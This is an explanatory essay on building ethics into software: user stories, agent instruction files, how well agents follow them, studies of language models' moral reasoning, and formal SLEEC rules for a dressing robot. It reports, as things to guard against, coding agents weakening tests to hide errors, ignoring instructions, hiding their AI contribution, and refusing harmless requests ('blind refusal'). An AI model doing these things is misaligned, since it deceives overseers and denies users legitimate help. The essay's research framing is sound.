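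Two of the published examples show how much can get lost at this stage. In one, a passenger with a vehicle wants to know what information the port is processing. The acceptance criterion repeats the workshop note word for word, so the rewriting added a user and a reason but made the requirement no more precise. The other began with the note "Why are you asking my data and for what?" In the resulting story, a passenger wants to know what data the port collects and why, but the acceptance criterion requires only a detailed document that customers can request. The port could meet this criterion even if no passenger knew the document existed. A better test might be to ask 20 passengers at the gate what the port records about them.

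For the first trial, teaching staff checked whether the students had implemented their stories. Halme and colleagues have no such data for the second and third, and they rely on the general assumption that developers are more likely to implement well-written stories. This matters for the port project, because a team that completed ten of its 254 stories in every two-week sprint and did nothing else would need about a year to finish. The product owner would have to rank the stories, and Halme and colleagues did not examine how anyone does this.

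The definition of an ethical user story is also a problem. Halme and colleagues count a story as ethical only if it relates to a chosen framework, because otherwise people could not agree on what "ethical" meant. This makes classification easier, but a routine story about backups could count as ethical even though a serious concern would not if it appeared on none of the 21 cards in ECCOLA, the framework they used. All three trials used ECCOLA, which members of the same group had developed, so they don't show how well the format works with other frameworks.

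### Instruction files for coding agents

Many developers now also write instructions for coding agents, AI systems that write, change and test code with little human help. They put lasting instructions in a context file, a plain-text file that is stored with the project's code and that the agent reads at the start of each session. AGENTS.md is a common format that works with several agents, and CLAUDE.md is the version for Anthropic's Claude Code. Most of these instructions are technical, such as how to build the program and how its parts fit together. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found instructions for agents in 26.3 percent of 22,854 popular projects on the code-sharing platform GitHub.

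A context file can preserve a moral requirement after the team has finished the story that introduced it. Suppose the diary app's developers design the recording function to allow pauses of fifteen seconds. Six months later, somebody asks a coding agent to reduce the app's battery use, and the agent shortens the permitted pause to three seconds. The moral story is closed by then, and the new task doesn't mention aphasia. The developers could guard against this by adding a line to the context file that explains the fifteen-second limit and instructs the agent not to change it.

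Treude, Baltes and Cheong (2026), in *Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents*, looked for ethical instructions of this kind in 25 projects whose files seemed likely to contain them, and published excerpts from six. One project instructs agents to "follow all guidelines for ethical AI", including keeping a human in the loop and being transparent. The researchers point out that it is unclear what an agent should do differently after reading this.

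Another project's file for agents includes names such as John Smith, José García and Lakshmi Patel, with an instruction to check whether people with the same qualifications but different names get different results. This is much closer to a good acceptance criterion because the agent can test it. Other examples include instructions to write for people who are not native English speakers and to avoid moral lectures. Treude and colleagues selected the projects deliberately, so their examples show what developers can write but not how often they do so.

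### How often ethical instructions appear

*Ethics by Configuration* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, 2026) provides the first large count. The researchers collected 40,079 English-language configuration files from 8,893 public projects in August 2026. Besides context files, the collection includes "skills" (instructions for a particular kind of task), definitions of specialised agents, permission settings and small scripts. Two language models compared each section of each file with the Australian government's eight principles for AI, and a file counted as ethics-related if either model flagged it. From a sample checked by humans, the researchers estimate that about 85 percent of the flagged files were ethics-related and that the models found about 89 percent of all ethics-related files.

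They found ethics-related instructions in 39.4 percent of the files and 61.5 percent of the projects. The principles were very unevenly represented:

| Principle | Share of all files | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Ask a person before making the change |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain the changes and admit what you did not test |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and access keys out of the code |
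| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Do not delete work or weaken tests |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and support screen readers |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Report decisions so that people can object |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Offer options without steering the user |
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | 0.6% | Do not overload volunteer maintainers |

Gao and colleagues counted every instruction whose content matched a principle, whatever the developer's motive. The 39.4 percent figure doesn't mean that developers deliberated about ethics when they wrote those files, or even that they thought of these instructions as ethical. Many programmers would describe keeping passwords out of the code, for example, as ordinary good practice.

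The instructions are often specific. Gao and colleagues read 702 samples and sorted them into 30 categories. One project requires agents to translate each new label into all 11 languages it supports. Another forbids agents to say that code works when they have only compiled it (translated it into runnable form) and not tested it. Ethical instructions appeared in 55.8 percent of skills, which are specialised files, and in 37.1 percent of the more general context files. Developers seem to think of such rules more readily when they describe a particular task, much as the Munich group would expect.

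The instructions are concrete partly because they are narrow. None of the 93 fairness samples dealt with discrimination or bias, although the Australian principle covers both, so the test with different names that Treude and colleagues found must be rare. Across all the samples, 57 percent mentioned developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community, and only 20 percent mentioned end users or society, the group that includes the teenager with aphasia.

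This is partly natural, because a context file exists to guide work on the code. A rule can also benefit people it doesn't mention, and public GitHub projects may differ from company software. But a team that relied on its context file as its record of moral requirements would probably protect itself better than it protected its users.

Written instructions can also work against an ethical principle. Fifteen of the transparency samples dealt with whether to disclose that AI had contributed to the code. Six of these were instructions for the agent to leave out or remove any sign of AI's contribution.

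### Whether agents follow the instructions

An instruction file has no way to check whether the agent obeyed it. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) warns that a missed instruction may therefore go unnoticed unless the team adds other checks. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on compliance. The study turned instructions from real context files into small programs that checked agents' code changes. The agents complied more often than not, but the instructions split sharply between those they followed consistently and those they never followed. Compliance also varied with the type of instruction and the agent.

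This split matters more than the average because an agent that always follows the rule about file names and never follows the one about pauses will look reliable to anyone who checks only the file names. If the agent instead ignored each rule one time in ten, a team could catch many of the failures by checking its work repeatedly. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* also cites a study by McMillan, who found that adherence drops as a session goes on.

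These studies examined instructions in general. Gao and colleagues stress that nobody has tested whether agents follow the ethical instructions in their collection. Some, such as the requirement to translate every label, should be easy to check. Others, such as not steering the user towards one option, leave little trace in the code, so the method used in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* probably couldn't show whether agents follow them.

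A team should therefore back up a written rule with a technical barrier where possible. Gao and colleagues suggest permission settings that stop an agent from reading files that contain passwords, and scripts that scan every change before the agent saves it. Such settings and scripts made up only 1.4 percent of the ethics-related files they found, although this may be an underestimate because a script can block an action without any mention of a principle. Researchers have also developed machine-checkable formal rules for system behaviour.

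The diary team could add an automated test that plays a recording with a twelve-second pause and fails if the app stops listening. The agent that tried to save battery power would then get an error message, even if it had ignored the context file. It might still change the test to make the error disappear, which some developers evidently expect, since they explicitly forbid it. The team could require a person to approve any change to that test.

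### Human judgement when agents write the code

Gogoll argues that coding assistants increase developers' ethical responsibility. In his interview with bidt, he gave two reasons: the assistants don't understand the social or moral context in which people will use the code, and they take no responsibility for its effects. Language models may become more morally competent, which would weaken the first reason, but the second would still hold. If the diary app cuts off a teenager in mid-sentence, for example, the company can't pass the teenager's complaint on to the agent.

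This shows that people still have to answer for the code, but not that they will be able to judge it. As agents write more of the code, human judgement becomes more necessary but also harder to exercise, because people have less time for each part. If five developers each spend two hours a day reviewing code and the team produces 500 new lines a day, they can spend 72 seconds on each line. If agents raise the output to 5,000 lines, the developers have about seven seconds per line.

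Judging by the instruction files, developers seem to have already run into this problem. One open-source project limits each person's agents to ten proposed changes per day so that human reviewers can keep up. In the accountability samples, 60 percent of the files required a person to approve something before the agent acted, but only 16 percent called for a person to review the result. Approval is quicker than review, but it may make developers feel in control without giving them much chance of finding a mistake. Gao and colleagues cite research in which people using AI assistants often wrote less secure code while believing it was more secure.

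Agents also threaten the Munich group's reliance on what developers notice while they program, a part of its approach that Gogoll did not discuss in the interview. In the group's example of the talking doll, Bob thought of burglars because he was working on the network connection. If an agent had built the connection, it would have made dozens of small choices, and Bob might have seen only its report that the doll was now online.

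Some projects already have rules that could restore part of what is lost. In 41 percent of the accountability samples, developers wanted the agent to leave certain decisions to a person, for example by stopping when a task was unclear or had several options. But this helps only if the agent recognises when a choice matters. A team could make the rule more specific by requiring the agent to list every change that affects what data the product records or sends, or how long it keeps that data. Bob could read such a list in a few minutes and would have a reasonable chance of noticing that the doll sends data only when somebody is at home.

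## Can machines do the moral deliberation?

If a coding agent can list every change that affects personal data, a team might also ask it to judge whether those changes are acceptable. The Munich group's 2020 working paper called such imitation of human deliberation far beyond the research of the time. Zuber and colleagues had four arguments for leaving the weighing to developers:

- *Duties.* Reasons often fail to determine a single decision, and a machine cannot settle a conflict of duties by maximising some quantity.
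- *Causes.* Learning systems find patterns in data, but they cannot work out what would have happened in other circumstances.
- *Dissent.* A statistical model of many people's opinions ignores or dilutes the opinion of the one person who disagrees.
- *Responsibility.* Software only carries things out. It cannot justify its decisions, make well-founded exceptions or act as a moral agent.

The arguments about causes and dissent are about the technology of 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The arguments about duties and responsibility are mostly philosophical, so building better software isn't enough to refute them.

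### Which machines the group excludes

James Moor's classification, which the group uses to limit its subject, has four types of system:

| Type | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical-impact agent | Has good or bad effects on people, whatever its makers intended | A navigation app that sends traffic past a school |
| Implicit ethical agent | Follows a design that already contains moral evaluations | An automatic door that cannot crush an arm |
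| Explicit ethical agent | Works out what ought to be done, at least in one field | A program that weighs a patient's wishes against the benefits of treatment |
| Full ethical agent | Deliberates in many kinds of situation and can justify its decisions | An adult human being |

The EDAP scheme covers impact agents and implicit agents, and excludes explicit and full ones. Language models are hard to place because the companies that train them build in evaluations, as engineers do with the door, but the models also produce moral arguments about cases nobody anticipated. They don't fit the group's description of the systems it rejects either, because they learn to discuss morality largely from ordinary text rather than from an added moral rule.

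The exclusion rests on a view of practical reason that the project leader Julian Nida-Rümelin takes partly from Aristotle. Zuber and colleagues write that applying a principle to a case takes judgement, which deduction alone cannot supply and no algorithm can capture. They add that a virtue involves a decision and an attitude towards the world as well as a habit. For example, a developer who deletes footage of undressed patients has to understand why it matters, decide to do it, and keep to that decision when a manager asks them to reconsider. A machine that always gave the right answer would presumably still lack practical reason in this sense.

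The working paper accepts that machines can be rational in a narrower sense, because they can follow the rules of decision theory. It also says that developers can teach them traffic rules and rules of politeness fairly easily. But it denies that machines can be reasonable, which would include giving reasons for a decision and knowing when to depart from a rule.

### Machine ethics before language models

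The working paper gives two examples of other researchers who were trying to build the explicit agents that the Munich group left out. In 2017, Vincent Conitzer, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues looked for general methods of moral decision making, such as adding moral considerations to game theory or training a system on people's judgements about dilemmas. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn argued that machines could have moral capacities in a limited, functional sense, and outlined a care system for elderly people that would adapt to its user's values.

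Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson had already built an early system of this kind, MedEthEx, with colleagues. According to *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, the ethicist rated how strongly four duties applied (respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good, and justice) and said which response was right overall. The program then searched for a rule that explained all these judgements.

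Suppose the ethicist accepts a refusal when the patient would only recover more slowly, but wants the doctor to try again when the patient might die and seems confused. MedEthEx could infer that a severe danger combined with doubtful autonomy outweighs a refusal, and apply this rule to a new patient. It would not need to add up benefits and choose the highest total, so a machine can handle conflicts of duty without being consequentialist. But MedEthEx needs one definite answer for each training case, so it predicts what one particular ethicist would advise and can't learn from two who disagree.

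Slides published by the US National Academies describe a more modest use of such models in decisions about who should receive a kidney. People train a model of their own moral views while they are calm and have time to think. The model then warns them when a decision doesn't fit those views. It has to be simple enough for them to understand and correct.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues took a broader approach with Delphi, a language model they presented in 2021. They trained it on people's moral judgements to give a short verdict on any action a user typed in. A verdict without reasons would be of little use to an EDAP team, which has to justify its decision to others.

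The Munich group's scepticism was reasonable at the time. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar recalls that until about mid-2022 he mostly thought machine ethics was a waste of time, because the systems were nowhere near perceiving what mattered morally in a situation. Lazar, who has co-written several of the most favourable studies of frontier models, now thinks they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human.

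### Counterfactual questions and lost opinions

The working paper's example about causes comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A learning system can easily find which products supermarket customers buy together, but this data does not reveal how likely a customer who bought a product would have been to buy it at twice the price. Answering that requires a theory of how prices affect purchases. Moral deliberation is full of similar questions. For example, a call-centre team has to ask, before anyone has tried it, how employees would behave if software monitored their voices for anger.

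The argument holds for a program that has only a list of purchases, but it no longer holds for machines in general, because language models learn from text that includes economics. A current model can explain that sales data alone cannot answer Pearl's question, and then estimate an answer from an explicit assumption. If demand has a constant price elasticity of −0.5, for instance, doubling the price multiplies sales by 2 to the power of −0.5, or about 0.71, so about seven purchases in ten would remain. Pearl's point that data need a theory still holds, but a machine can get the theory from other sources, much as people do. Zuber and colleagues also limited their claim, saying that such reasoning was reserved for humans "to date", and they cited early research on teaching it to machines.

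Models still miss causal links. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, includes a case about AI chess tutors. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that students who rely on a tutor may think less independently and therefore do worse in their next tournament. GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, identified this link. Such omissions are a reason to check a model's work, just as one would check a colleague's.

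The argument about dissent starts from John Stuart Mill's view that a free society should tolerate opinions that contradict the prevailing one. If 99 people rate something at 100 and one person rates it at −1, a linear model can either discard the −1 as an outlier or average all the ratings to get 98.99, a number nobody chose. Zuber and colleagues add that neural networks and decision trees would reproduce only the majority's view unless they had other information about the dissenter. Developers deliberately prevent such models from fitting single data points too closely.

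Even in 2020, this problem came mainly from asking for a single number, since a program that stored all 100 ratings would have preserved the dissent. Language models can also explain the reasons for a minority view. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the business professor Christian Terwiesch points out that one model can argue in the style of Mother Teresa, Barack Obama or the author Sam Harris.

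Models reason better within some ethical theories than others. *MoReBench* used a separate set of 150 scenarios to test how well models reason within one of five theories. They scored 65.9 percent on average for Kantian deontology and 64.8 percent for utilitarianism, but 58.0 percent for Aristotelian virtue ethics. An EDAP team that used a model in phase V would therefore probably get better arguments about duties and consequences than about character.

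The remaining concern is how much weight a model gives to each opinion. According to Scientific American, earlier studies found language models less aligned with the moral views of non-Western populations. A model can also omit an opinion when it summarises. Suppose 19 call-centre employees welcome sentiment analysis, and one who stammers objects that the software will misjudge her. If the model's summary is that employees were "largely in favour", the team loses the most useful comment in the survey. The team could avoid this by asking the model to list every objection separately, however few people raised it.

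### How good the models' moral reasons are

The first experiments tested which moral reasoning people preferred. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had people compare ten pairs of answers to moral questions, with one answer in each pair by a university student and the other by GPT-4. Raters preferred GPT-4's answers. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributed the preference to the style of those answers.

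In an experiment published in 2025, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a stronger human competitor, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column for *The New York Times*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated advice from both on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

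The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in Scientific American that people who read an answer quickly may reject it even though Appiah had thought about it at length. This seriously weakens the ratings as a measure of good advice, since the best answer to a dilemma is sometimes unwelcome. Terwiesch and colleagues partly meet the objection with a similar experiment whose judges included ethics experts as well as students and people recruited online. They found no significant difference between GPT-4 and Appiah.

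*MoReBench* tests the reasoning in more detail. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, with at least 20 per scenario. A criterion might require an answer to consider a particular person's interests or to explain why one consideration outweighs another. The experts weighted each criterion from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. A language model checked which criteria each answer met.

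On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81.1 percent of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9 percent of those for showing how different moral considerations fit together (the paper's running text gives 41.5 percent for the latter). Performance in mathematics or programming did not predict the results. Two Claude models tended to recommend a balanced compromise without concrete steps, which would not help a team that has to decide by the end of a meeting.

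These scores look less poor when compared with those of experts. For 30 of the scenarios, two groups of experts wrote strong arguments of about 500 words each for opposite conclusions. The two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, with no significant difference between the groups. The test therefore does not seem to favour a particular conclusion, and a score far below the maximum doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning is bad.

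Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the test underestimated the models because it had them write an analysis, whereas the philosophers had listed what a good analysis should contain. When Zhu and Lazar had three leading models write such lists for 100 scenarios, the lists covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points. The same models' ordinary answers had scored between 68.2 and 71.9 percent.

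They also found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the test's rule against being too specific. Some required two things at once, such as a solution that was "suitable and humane". After GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote these criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is good evidence that models can identify most of the considerations a philosopher would think of, but weaker evidence that they can weigh them. Mistral 7B, a small and much older model, covered 85.7 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54.1 percent. Listing considerations seems much easier than using them. With the rewritten criteria, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 percent and the much larger Claude Sonnet 4 only 84.2 percent, so the revised test may also be so easy that it can't distinguish good reasoning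 from mediocre reasoning.

Even the list is useful to an EDAP team. A current language model would very likely have flagged that the group's call-centre example leaves out the customers' values.

### Whether the models follow the reasons they give

A model can give good reasons for a decision that those reasons did not produce. In *Nature* in 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, distinguished moral performance (giving acceptable answers) from moral competence (giving acceptable answers based on morally relevant considerations). A co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, told UAB Reporter (2026) that "you can perform well but not understand". He does not think current systems have moral competence but believes future ones might.

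Whether a system makes good moral judgments for the right reasons affects what a company can safely delegate to it. A system might correctly judge that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, and that the day of the week makes no difference. If it reached those judgments for the wrong reasons, it might then fail on a less familiar case. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it.

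Researchers can look for such failures by changing something that should not affect the answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. Where self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger bias towards doing nothing, known as omission bias. A second study with 490 people found the same bias, and also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so their advice depended on how the question was phrased.

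Such a bias could easily mislead a development team. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether the care robot should keep its recordings and when asked whether it should delete them. Omission bias could also lead a model to advise against a protection that a team can't agree on, such as the talking doll's dummy traffic. Asking the question both ways takes a minute and would reveal the contradictory answers, but it might not reveal the omission bias.

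*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that models' choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars shifted when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models in 50,400 trials and found that protected characteristics of the people in a dilemma influenced every model's choices.

The newest results are more favourable but measure something different. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) evaluated several skills separately, such as identifying relevant features, weighing them and noticing when information is missing. According to Lazar, a co-author, judges rated the models' analyses at least as highly as people's, but the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details. That experiment used only twelve cases.

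Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested eight models on 1,000 cases. The models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first from a clean description and then after the researchers had added an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat. A program measured how similar the lists were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Lists for the same case with and without distractions averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists from unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not their content.

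Kilov and colleagues point out that a model producing the same vague list for every version of a case would pass this test perfectly. The result also seems to contradict a finding by Shaw and colleagues, reported by Zhu and Lazar, that emotional distractions could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 percent even in fairly clear cases. Both findings may be correct, because a model could recognise each time that privacy and safety are at stake and still decide differently after reading a sad story. For a company that wants to delegate decisions, a stable verdict matters more than a stable list.

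Lazar reports that he, Elena Ajayi and Angelica Chowdhury tested whether a model's evaluations are coherent. They wrote 100 series of seven statements, each a little better than the one before. A series might begin with preventing one injury and end with preventing a thousand. The models almost always put the seven statements in the right order. The researchers then compared each statement repeatedly with unrelated alternatives, expecting a model to choose the better versions more often. The best models scored only between 70 and 80 percent for coherence. Lazar admits that people are often incoherent too, but other people and institutions hold them to what they have said.

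These inconsistencies matter for EDAP because it relies on written reasons. A team's record of a model's explanation helps a works council or a court only if the explanation is related to the decision. *MoReBench* compared the quality of models' intermediate reasoning with that of their final answers and found at most a moderate correlation (0.47, p = 0.08), and only after correcting for length. The researchers concluded that they needed more evidence to say whether the two were consistent.

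### Duties, exceptions and responsibility

The Munich group argues, in part, that optimisation cannot resolve conflicts between duties and rights. This counts against a machine that adds up benefits and chooses the largest total, but much less against a language model. Developers use optimisation to train a language model, but when it discusses the care robot, it can treat the patient's privacy as a limit that no saving would justify crossing. MedEthEx, a far simpler system, could also handle conflicting duties.

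The other claim, that reasons often leave several decisions open, does not depend on the state of technology. But it applies equally to people, a point accepted in the EDAP scheme. A team could hardly reject a machine's defensible, well-reasoned decision just because the reasons also allowed other decisions. Since neither people nor machines can calculate a single correct decision in such cases, it matters who chooses among the defensible ones.

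Nida-Rümelin's appeal to attitude is harder to assess. If an attitude is a stable disposition to act on certain reasons, researchers can test for it, and the results so far are mixed. If an attitude requires caring about the patient, written tests probably can't detect it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack moral competence if it requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others.

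A system might not need to care about privacy to protect it, just as the group's automatic door doesn't need to care about safety, as long as engineers can specify in advance what the system must do. They can do this for the door, but a moral adviser is supposed to handle cases that nobody specified. In such cases people rely on a colleague's character, and so far they have little reason to rely on a model's in the same way.

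The working paper also says that machines can't make well-founded exceptions to rules. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali tested something close to this in a study of what they call "blind refusal". They wrote requests for help in getting around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules, where helping would harm nobody, and compared them with requests that a model should clearly refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds at nearly the same high rate. xAI's Grok was just as undiscriminating, but it often helped, even with harmful requests. Claude and Gemini distinguished between the two kinds noticeably better, though they also defended some bad rules.

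Suppose a care home forbids its staff to tell patients that a robot is filming them, and a nurse asks a model how to tell them anyway. If the model refuses as firmly as it would refuse a request to steal patients' records, it is following a rule without judging it, as the Munich group would expect. But the differences between companies' models suggest that the cause is training, as Lazar also argues. The group identified a common failure but wrongly treated it as a limit of all software.

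Language models can now give justifications easily. But Gogoll's point that coding assistants take no responsibility also applies to moral advice, since a model has nothing to lose if its advice is wrong, however well it scores on tests.

People can be responsible for a decision without doing all the weighing themselves. A hospital answers for the settings of a ventilator that adjusts itself, and a company answers for decisions that a supplier prepared. But the people responsible need enough time to examine the decision, just as they need time to examine code that agents write.

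### Who has the authority to decide

Even a model that reasoned well and acted reliably on its reasons would still not have the right to decide for others. A law professor may understand a case better than the judge but cannot pass sentence. In the call centre, the works council has a say because employees elected it. A language model might write a better objection to sentiment analysis than the council would, but it cannot agree to the software on the employees' behalf.

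This is a stronger argument for the Munich group's position than most in the working paper, because it doesn't depend on the machine's weaknesses. It also raises a problem for the group, since developers have no obvious authority over employees or patients either. A company that used a model would at least have to consult the people affected and record its reasons, as the group expects of a team.

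People can also give a machine limited authority. A hospital committee could decide in advance to have a model rank patients for kidney transplants, and the committee could publish the criteria and let patients appeal. The ranking would then have whatever legitimacy the committee has. Such delegation is easier to defend for a narrow task with a stable purpose than for product development, where the team often discovers mid-sprint that it has to consider something new.

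Zuber and colleagues go further and consider it undesirable to let technology reflect for us on how we want to live, even if it could. But a team can use a model without giving up its own reflection. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a view that artificial moral advisors should help people examine a dilemma and question their assumptions, not act as authorities. In the EDAP scheme, a model could suggest missing stakeholders in phase II, look for biases in phase III and supply each ethical theory's arguments in phase V.

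People would still make the judgement in phase VI. They would do well to write down their own views before reading the model's recommendation, because a fluent recommendation can easily end a discussion. The model might then be most useful for producing the best case against what the team has just decided.

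## Writing norms as rules that a machine can check

Once people have judged how a machine should behave, they can write their judgement as a rule precise enough for software to check. The EDAP scheme ends with a check of the finished system but does not specify how a team should carry it out. Robotics researchers have developed a fairly exact method that uses SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A SLEEC rule specifies how a system must respond to an event, and when it must respond differently.

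Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), at the University of York, set out how to derive such rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Their example is a robot that helps people dress at home. A human carer would close the curtains first and make sure the room was warm without needing a rule, but the robot will do so only if somebody has thought of it beforehand. Like the Munich group, Townsend and colleagues leave the moral reasoning to people. They think the robot's designers need empathy, and don't expect to build it into the robot itself.

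### From a principle to a rule

The process begins with general principles. For the dressing robot, these are to benefit the user, avoid harming her, respect her autonomy and protect her privacy. Townsend and colleagues take such principles from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of seven basic duties, and from laws, professional codes, religious doctrines and social customs. They do not rank the principles, because they think the importance of each depends on the situation.

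"Respect her autonomy" is too general for a robot to follow, so the rule-writers choose a concrete proxy, such as obtaining consent. They also ask engineers what the robot can sense and do. The dressing robot can recognise speech, estimate the user's posture with cameras, call a support team, and open or close the curtains. A rule can refer only to things the robot can do, though a good rule may justify adding an ability. Abilities also cause problems. For example, a camera-based motion sensor intrudes on privacy more than an infrared one.

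The rule-writers can now write a first rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them. This respects her autonomy. They then ask lawyers, ethicists, carers and users when the rule would have bad results. Somebody points out that the user may be undressed, so the rule-writers add an exception. If she is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and tells her why.

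The rule-writers question the new version in the same way. It protects the user's privacy, but the robot's refusal might upset her badly, which conflicts with the principle of avoiding harm. They therefore add a second exception, under which the robot opens the curtains if she is highly distressed. For each exception, they record which principles it supports and which it works against. The second exception supports autonomy and psychological health but reduces privacy.

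This result is open to question. A competent adult is arguably entitled to open her own bedroom curtains whatever she is wearing, but under this rule the robot opens them only if she becomes highly distressed. It could instead warn her and then obey if she repeated the request. The process makes such objections easier to raise, because anyone can read the decision in a sentence or two, but it can't guarantee that somebody will raise them. Under another published rule, the robot closes the curtains while it dresses the user, unless she lives on the third floor or above. The rule-writers apparently did not consider that people in a tower block across the street could see in.

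Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions is ever complete. They mention another exception to the curtain rule, which is that nobody could see in at night with the lights off. They suggest stopping when further work would no longer increase anyone's confidence in the rule. In practice, people will often stop because they have run out of ideas, so it matters whom the rule-writers ask. Four engineers would probably run out sooner than a group that included a carer and somebody who needs help with dressing.

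### The curtain rule in logic

Researchers have since developed a small formal language for these rules, which lawyers, ethicists and regulators have also been able to use. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes its two parts. Definitions list the events that can happen, such as a request or an alarm, and the "measures" that the system can read at any time, such as whether the user is dressed. The rules then combine these using a few keywords:

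- *When* introduces the event that triggers the rule, along with any conditions.
- *Then* introduces the required response.
- *Within* sets a time limit for the response.
- *Unless* introduces an exception, which can have its own response.

The curtain rule looks roughly like this:

```
when CurtainRequest then OpenCurtains
  unless userUndressed then RefuseAndExplain
  unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains
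```

"Unless" is the hardest of these words to translate into logic. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) discuss it in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, using the sentence "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". Strictly speaking, this means only that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. Many people would also infer that she misses the meeting if she is in Rome, but she might join remotely. In the same way, "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" does not forbid the robot from opening them when the user is undressed, so the rule-writers have to state separately what it should do then.

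Troquard and colleagues turn the full rule into three logical statements. Let *a* mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, *d* that she is dressed and *h* that she is highly distressed. The robot's possible duties are *o* (open the curtains), *n* (do not open them) and *s* (say why not). The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then":

- a ∧ d → o
- a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
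- a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o

Together these cover every case:

| Asks (a) | Dressed (d) | Highly distressed (h) | What the robot must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Yes or no | Nothing under this rule |
| Yes | Yes | No | Open the curtains |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Open the curtains |
| Yes | No | No | Keep them closed and explain why |
| Yes | No | Yes | Open the curtains |

In the last row, both exceptions apply and the later one overrides the earlier one.

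A computer can work out the robot's duty with a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true at once. To test the last row, an engineer enters the three statements along with the facts (*a* is true, *d* is false, *h* is true) and the opposite of the expected duty (*o* is false). The third statement requires *o* to be true, so the solver finds no solution, which proves that the robot must open the curtains.

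The solver, however, treats *o* and *n* as two unrelated letters, so it would accept rules that require a robot to open the curtains and also keep them closed. Somebody has to add a statement that the robot can't do both.

Troquard and colleagues also prove that working out what follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete. This means no known method is fast for every rule set, because the number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no condition and reaches about 33 million with 25 conditions. Solvers can usually exclude most combinations without trying each one, and the rule sets for robots have so far been small.

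### Faults in a set of rules

A rule that looks sensible by itself may cause trouble in combination with others, especially if a lawyer wrote one and a carer wrote another. The main tools look for four kinds of fault, and each fault corresponds to a question that a solver can answer:

| Fault | Question for the solver | Answer that reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | In this situation, can the robot obey every rule? | No |
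| Redundancy | Can the robot break this rule while obeying all the others? | No |
| Missing case | Can something harmful happen although the robot obeys every rule? | Yes |
| Over-restriction | Can the robot do its job while obeying every rule? | No |

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter curtain rule, in which the robot must open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request unless the user is underdressed. The exception lifts this duty without setting another, so a robot that opened the curtains on an underdressed user would not break the rule. The solver can find this gap only if somebody has thought of the harm and entered "the curtains open while the user is underdressed" as a concern.

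Redundancy is usually the least serious fault. If one rule requires the robot to close the curtains within five minutes and another within ten, the second adds nothing, and removing it makes the rules easier to review. But if the second rule comes from a law and the first from a user's preference, the team might want to keep both, since the user may change her mind.

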